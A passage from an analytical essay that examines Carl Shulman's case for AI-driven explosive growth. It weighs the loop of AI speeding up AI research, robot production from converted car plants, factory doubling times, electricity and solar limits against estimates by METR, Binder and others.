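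Growth in the model can still be very fast. The economy's growth rate equals the growth rate of computing power multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the American economy, which makes the multiplier about 1.3. If computing power doubled every year, output would multiply by about 2.5 each year. Restrepo rules out growth that accelerates toward infinity, but his practical disagreement with Shulman is over how fast the world can add computing power, which depends on factories and energy.

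### What investors expected

Patel also asked why financial markets showed no sign of this. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would borrow now to spend some of that wealth early, which would push up interest rates. They would also borrow if they expected the world to end.

Shulman agreed that interest rates should rise if investors came to expect an intelligence explosion, since anyone able to double their capital quickly would demand a high return for lending it. But he thought the first sign would be a rise in the share prices of AI companies and their suppliers. In the 2010s he and others had worked out which businesses would gain most, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Those shares had since beaten the market. He admitted that if investors expected the world economy to start growing much faster within ten years, the shares would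 be worth far more still, and AI companies should make up a large part of the world's investments.

Shulman accepted that his view was "contrary to the efficient market hypothesis", the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known. He thought investors were gradually correcting a mistake, as technology companies and universities had done after years of spending too little on AI. His share picks did well, but this supports his view only weakly, because they would also have done well in an ordinary technology boom. Low interest rates are evidence against explosive growth to the extent that investors had seriously considered it, and Shulman said almost nobody was examining the question with models as detailed as his. He had money in the wider AI industry, though not in the laboratories.

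### What had happened by late 2026

Shulman expected the gain in researchers' productivity that starts the loop to cut the doubling time for software from eight months to perhaps four. METR found a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

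In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The August figure is just under the 30 per cent at which, on Shulman's assumptions, the loop would start to accelerate without more chips or staff. The comparison is rough because the share of work Claude leads is a different measure from the share of labour it supplies.

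In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. They calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI ability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising. They also warn that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills used in AI research without improving as fast at other work. METR's finding about well-specified tasks does not rule this out.

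The loop has started in the sense Shulman meant, well before AI could replace whole research teams. But a doubling of speed is weak evidence about what comes next, because AI that does more of the research will speed it up for a while whether the returns are 0.8 or 3. The difference appears later, in whether doubling times keep getting shorter, and even that will be hard to see while companies keep adding chips and staff.

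## Robots, factories and energy

Shulman told Patel that many people can imagine AI on servers becoming very capable but cannot see how that would change industry, so he worked through the physical steps based on existing factories. In 2023, manufacturers were making hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and some of the better ones cost about $50,000. Carmakers were making more than 60 million cars a year and taking in over $2 trillion.

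Shulman thought robots mainly lacked good control software. Hands are among a robot's most expensive parts, partly because manufacturers make so few of them, and there is little demand for a hand that no program can use well. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the same point with historical examples. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can already do skilled physical work when a person controls them.

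### People as the first hands

Until there were enough robots, AI would guide people by phone and headset, explaining each movement so that untrained people could do skilled jobs. Shulman guessed that physical motion makes up about 10 per cent of work in rich countries, since most people sit in offices and even factory workers spend much of their time looking and deciding. If AI took over the rest, the same population could supply ten times as much manual labour. He also thought AI coaching might raise productivity five- or tenfold in poor countries, since average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn over $100,000.

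He called this view naive because it ignores the time it takes to build tools for all these workers. Ten times as many builders can't do ten times the work with the same number of cranes. Spoken instructions also don't give a beginner a welder's manual skill. But in Shulman's argument, these workers only have to build the first wave of robots.

### Converting the car industry

Those robots would come largely from car plants. Shulman cited the precedent of the Second World War, when American manufacturers switched from civilian goods to weapons over several years. He estimated that carmakers could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same mass of machinery as they do now.

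The mass of 60 million cars is about right for a billion robots. At 1.5 tonnes each, the cars weigh 90 billion kilograms, or 90 kilograms per robot. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes 90 million cars, 80-kilogram robots and a loss of half the mass in conversion, which gives about 840 million robots.

The cost is much harder to match. For a billion robots to cost no more to make than today's cars, each would have to cost about $2,000. Shulman said that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but by his own figures a car is worth about $22 a kilogram and a 90-kilogram robot costing $50,000 about $550. Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell its humanoid robot, Optimus, for $20,000. At that price, the car industry's revenue would pay for 100 million robots a year. Even that price may be some way off, since McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints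 into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 and finds that suppliers are not ready for large-scale production.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, look at how fast production of comparable products has grown, how long factories take to build and how many parts suppliers could make. According to Binder, Epoch AI found that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 would be plausible if demand surged. That is far below a billion, but many times the number of industrial robots made in 2023. If output keeps doubling, starting ten times lower delays reaching any given level by a little over three doublings, which is about six and a half years if each doubling takes two years, or six and a half months if each takes two months.

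### From payback time to doubling time

Shulman estimated that a robot able to replace the best factory workers around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. At a price of $50,000, it would pay for itself in months. But that return depends on human wages, which would stop being a useful measure once robots were common. He wanted to know the physical doubling time, meaning how long a set of robots, computers and factories takes to produce another set like itself.

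Fast doubling makes factories more expensive to use. A company that runs a factory for ten years can charge a tenth of its cost to each year's output. If industry has to double in one year, it needs a whole new factory for that year's growth, so Shulman multiplied capital costs by ten. He thought mass production, better designs and the end of wages could together cut costs by about as much, lowering the cost of a $50,000 robot to perhaps $5,000 before the tenfold increase. Even if that increase applied to the full $5,000, the robot would cost $50,000 again and still pay for itself within a year. He concluded that the doubling time would start at less than a year and then fall to months.

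In 2024 Shulman applied the same reasoning to chips, telling 80,000 Hours that TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the whole $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, TSMC would need $170 billion, or prices about 2.4 times as high. Buyers could easily pay that much more for a chip that earns back its price in under two weeks.

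This shows that buyers could afford rapid expansion, but not that TSMC could get the equipment, because ASML and its many specialised suppliers would also have to expand. Shulman replied that these companies grow well below their limits because they fear being left with idle plants and because skilled staff take years to train. Guaranteed demand would remove that fear, and AI would remove the training delay. He also pointed out that some makers of complex products have grown by 30 or 50 per cent a year for many years. But growth of 50 per cent a year means doubling every 1.7 years, so even the fastest of these examples grew more slowly than he predicts.

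### What industrial statistics imply

Binder has since made a more careful estimate. He works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Shulman advised, so this support comes from within Shulman's professional circle. But the estimate uses data from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) models an economy in which robots and computers replace all workers, while about 400 industries keep their 2017 production methods. It calculates the fastest steady growth rate, g, at which this economy can supply itself. At that rate, each year's output is just enough to provide the materials used in production, replace worn-out equipment and add new capital equal to g times the existing stock. If g is 0.59 a year, the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.59, or 1.2 years.

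Binder's results depend on how intensively plants run, how much people consume and which methods industry uses. The faster methods in the last row come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which allows for cheap, short-lived equipment and for techniques from earlier decades.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, all output reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| The same, with some output going to consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
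| Methods of 2017, without fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Existing and older methods chosen for speed | 4 to 8 months |

These figures fit Shulman's first claim, a doubling time of about a year, quite well. They also support a doubling time of some months without new inventions, provided that industry reorganises around speed.

Binder expects a much slower start than Shulman, who expected robots to do more physical work than humans in less than a year. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again, because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and too few of the machines that make other machines. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Four years may be too long, because Binder deliberately leaves out new technology, which Shulman's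 AI workers would produce in quantity. But better designs would still depend on the few machine-tool plants that exist at the start.

Construction time is another obstacle to doubling in months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as close to the best current practice. Since builders add materials gradually, the average part of such a factory waits about 84 days before it produces anything. In an economy that doubles every two months, materials put to immediate use could have grown 2.6-fold in that time. Doubling that fast would therefore require building factories much faster than Tesla did. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he would look for limits such as steps that cannot be hurried, like growing a crystal or letting metal cool, but he had not found one that would prevent fast growth.

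Chip production may be a limit of this kind. A commenter on Part 1 argued that advanced chips could hold back the whole system because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, so it could build extra capacity early. He also admitted that he hadn't studied the matter in detail, and that the problem might not be visible in his tables because they count chips within a larger sector.

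People would also have to choose growth over consumption. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods if the economy doubled every month. At the maximum rate, most of the output would be machinery, metals and factories, with very few consumer goods. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to keep reinvestment high, and finds that reinvesting half of all output still gives a doubling time of 20 months. The Effective Altruism Forum post that shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

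Governments could also block construction. Shulman accepted that rich countries restrict the building of homes and power plants, but thought that some country, perhaps the United Arab Emirates, would allow automated industry for the enormous profits. Refusing it could also leave a country militarily helpless, a greater loss than the somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity that countries gave up by restricting nuclear power. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last everywhere, but a weaker reason to doubt that a delay of a few years is possible, especially if the countries that make the chips and machine tools agree on one.

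### What living things show

Shulman used biology to show that matter can reproduce itself much faster than industry currently does. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes when food is plentiful. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double within a day, and duckweed takes a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and each new fly has a working body and a small brain.

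So no law of physics requires a doubling time of years, even for something that moves, senses and computes. But a fly grows from food that already contains complex molecules, while a robot needs mines, smelters and chip factories. Wiblin, one of the 80,000 Hours interviewers, pointed out that larger and more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Shulman agreed, but attributed much of this to the effort of finding food and, in humans, to years of learning. With unlimited food, chickens bred by farmers grow larger than wild adults within six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied onto a new computer without repeating its training.

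An existing AI can be loaded onto a new chip. Shulman noted that this wouldn't work with brains, even if a factory could grow them with as few resources as flies use, because brains wire themselves partly at random. He thought machines might one day combine biology's speed with a chip's precision, but he preferred not to rest his argument on that possibility.

Others disagree about whether the comparison with living things limits how fast robots could multiply. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) treat a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on that speed. A commenter replied that evolution would not necessarily have produced the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. Neither view applies much to the first generations of robots, which people and AI would have to build with existing industry.

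### Electricity for the chips

Shulman told Patel in 2023 that electricity had passed 1 per cent of the cost of a chip some time ago and was moving towards 10 per cent and beyond. He expected the cost of electricity to matter most if chips stopped improving. Factories could then make the same design for many years and spread the cost of research over far more units. The price of a chip might fall tenfold as a result, without a similar fall in the cost of its electricity.

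Recent figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each one costs about 9 cents an hour, on top of about 70 cents for the chip itself. Electricity is therefore about 11 per cent of the total, but would be more than half if the chip's price fell tenfold.

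Nine cents for electricity is still trivial next to a skilled worker's wage, so supply is a more serious limit than price. A billion H100-equivalents would need about 1.1 terawatts, nearly a third of the world's average generation of 3.5 terawatts (roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours a year). Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that AI's share of the world's electricity could perhaps rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. A billion chips would need slightly more than that.

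So far AI companies have grown by taking a larger share of the existing electricity supply. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and then to 1.9. The commenter who worried about chip factories thought chips would probably limit AI more than energy or money in the near term. But AI's electricity use cannot keep tripling every year once data centres take a large part of the total. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world builds power plants, and by Binder's figures, building them takes years even with robots doing the work.

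### How fast solar power could grow

Shulman's answer to the shortage was solar power. He told 80,000 Hours that the best panels already take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and that thin-film panels in sunny deserts take about eight months. If all the energy from the panels went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the stock of panels would double in 0.69 of that time, or five and a half months for the desert panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, also by Binder, uses this relationship to set an upper limit on growth.

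Building the panel factories would take extra energy, which would slow the doubling. Shulman thought a further tenfold improvement in panels would more than make up for this and reduce the doubling time to about a month. As evidence that such progress was possible, he cited the fall in solar panel prices from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. This evidence is indirect because the price of a panel includes wages, profits and interest as well as energy.

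Binder gives a better reason. Much of a solar panel's mass protects it outdoors for decades, and a fast-growing economy could use panels that last one year. Part 4 describes a system with short-lived panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines that would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Counting the factories and their construction time, Binder estimates that the system could double in about 16 days. The system depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He finds that an all-electric economy using current panels would take about 17 months to double.

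Doubling the energy supply every month therefore looks physically possible, though well beyond current technology. The rest of the economy might grow more slowly, since Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to reproduce quickly than power supplies.

### The limit set by sunlight and heat

Growth on Earth would end when industry ran out of sunlight to collect or could not get rid of its heat. In 2024 Shulman put the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at 2 × 10^17 watts and human energy use at about 10^13 watts. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers were as efficient as brains, that power would run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for every person alive.

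A million watts per person is close to the limit of what the planet could provide. 8 billion people would need 8 × 10^15 watts, while the solar panels in Part 4 would produce an estimated 6 × 10^15 if they covered all the world's land. The rest would have to come from more efficient panels or from the sea, where Shulman imagined floating solar platforms. Nuclear plants could supply the power without using all that land, but their heat would add to what the Earth absorbs from the sun. Adding 8 × 10^15 watts to the roughly 1.2 × 10^17 already absorbed would warm the planet by about 4°C, before counting any further effects on the climate. Solar panels would add less heat because they mostly use energy that would have become heat anyway. Shulman suggested moving computing into space, where he estimated that about 2 billion times as much energy is available.

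With present chips, which need 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a million watts per person would run about 900 H100-equivalents. If each counts as one brain, Shulman's figure of 50,000 is 55 times higher. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023, so the power needed fell by over 40 per cent in two years. If that rate continued, chips would match the brain's efficiency in about 14 years, though Moore's law may well end before then.

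By Shulman's figures, human energy use could grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before reaching this ceiling. That would take ten months at his fastest rate for solar power. At Binder's rate for an all-electric economy with current panels, it would take about 14 years after the slow first years of conversion.
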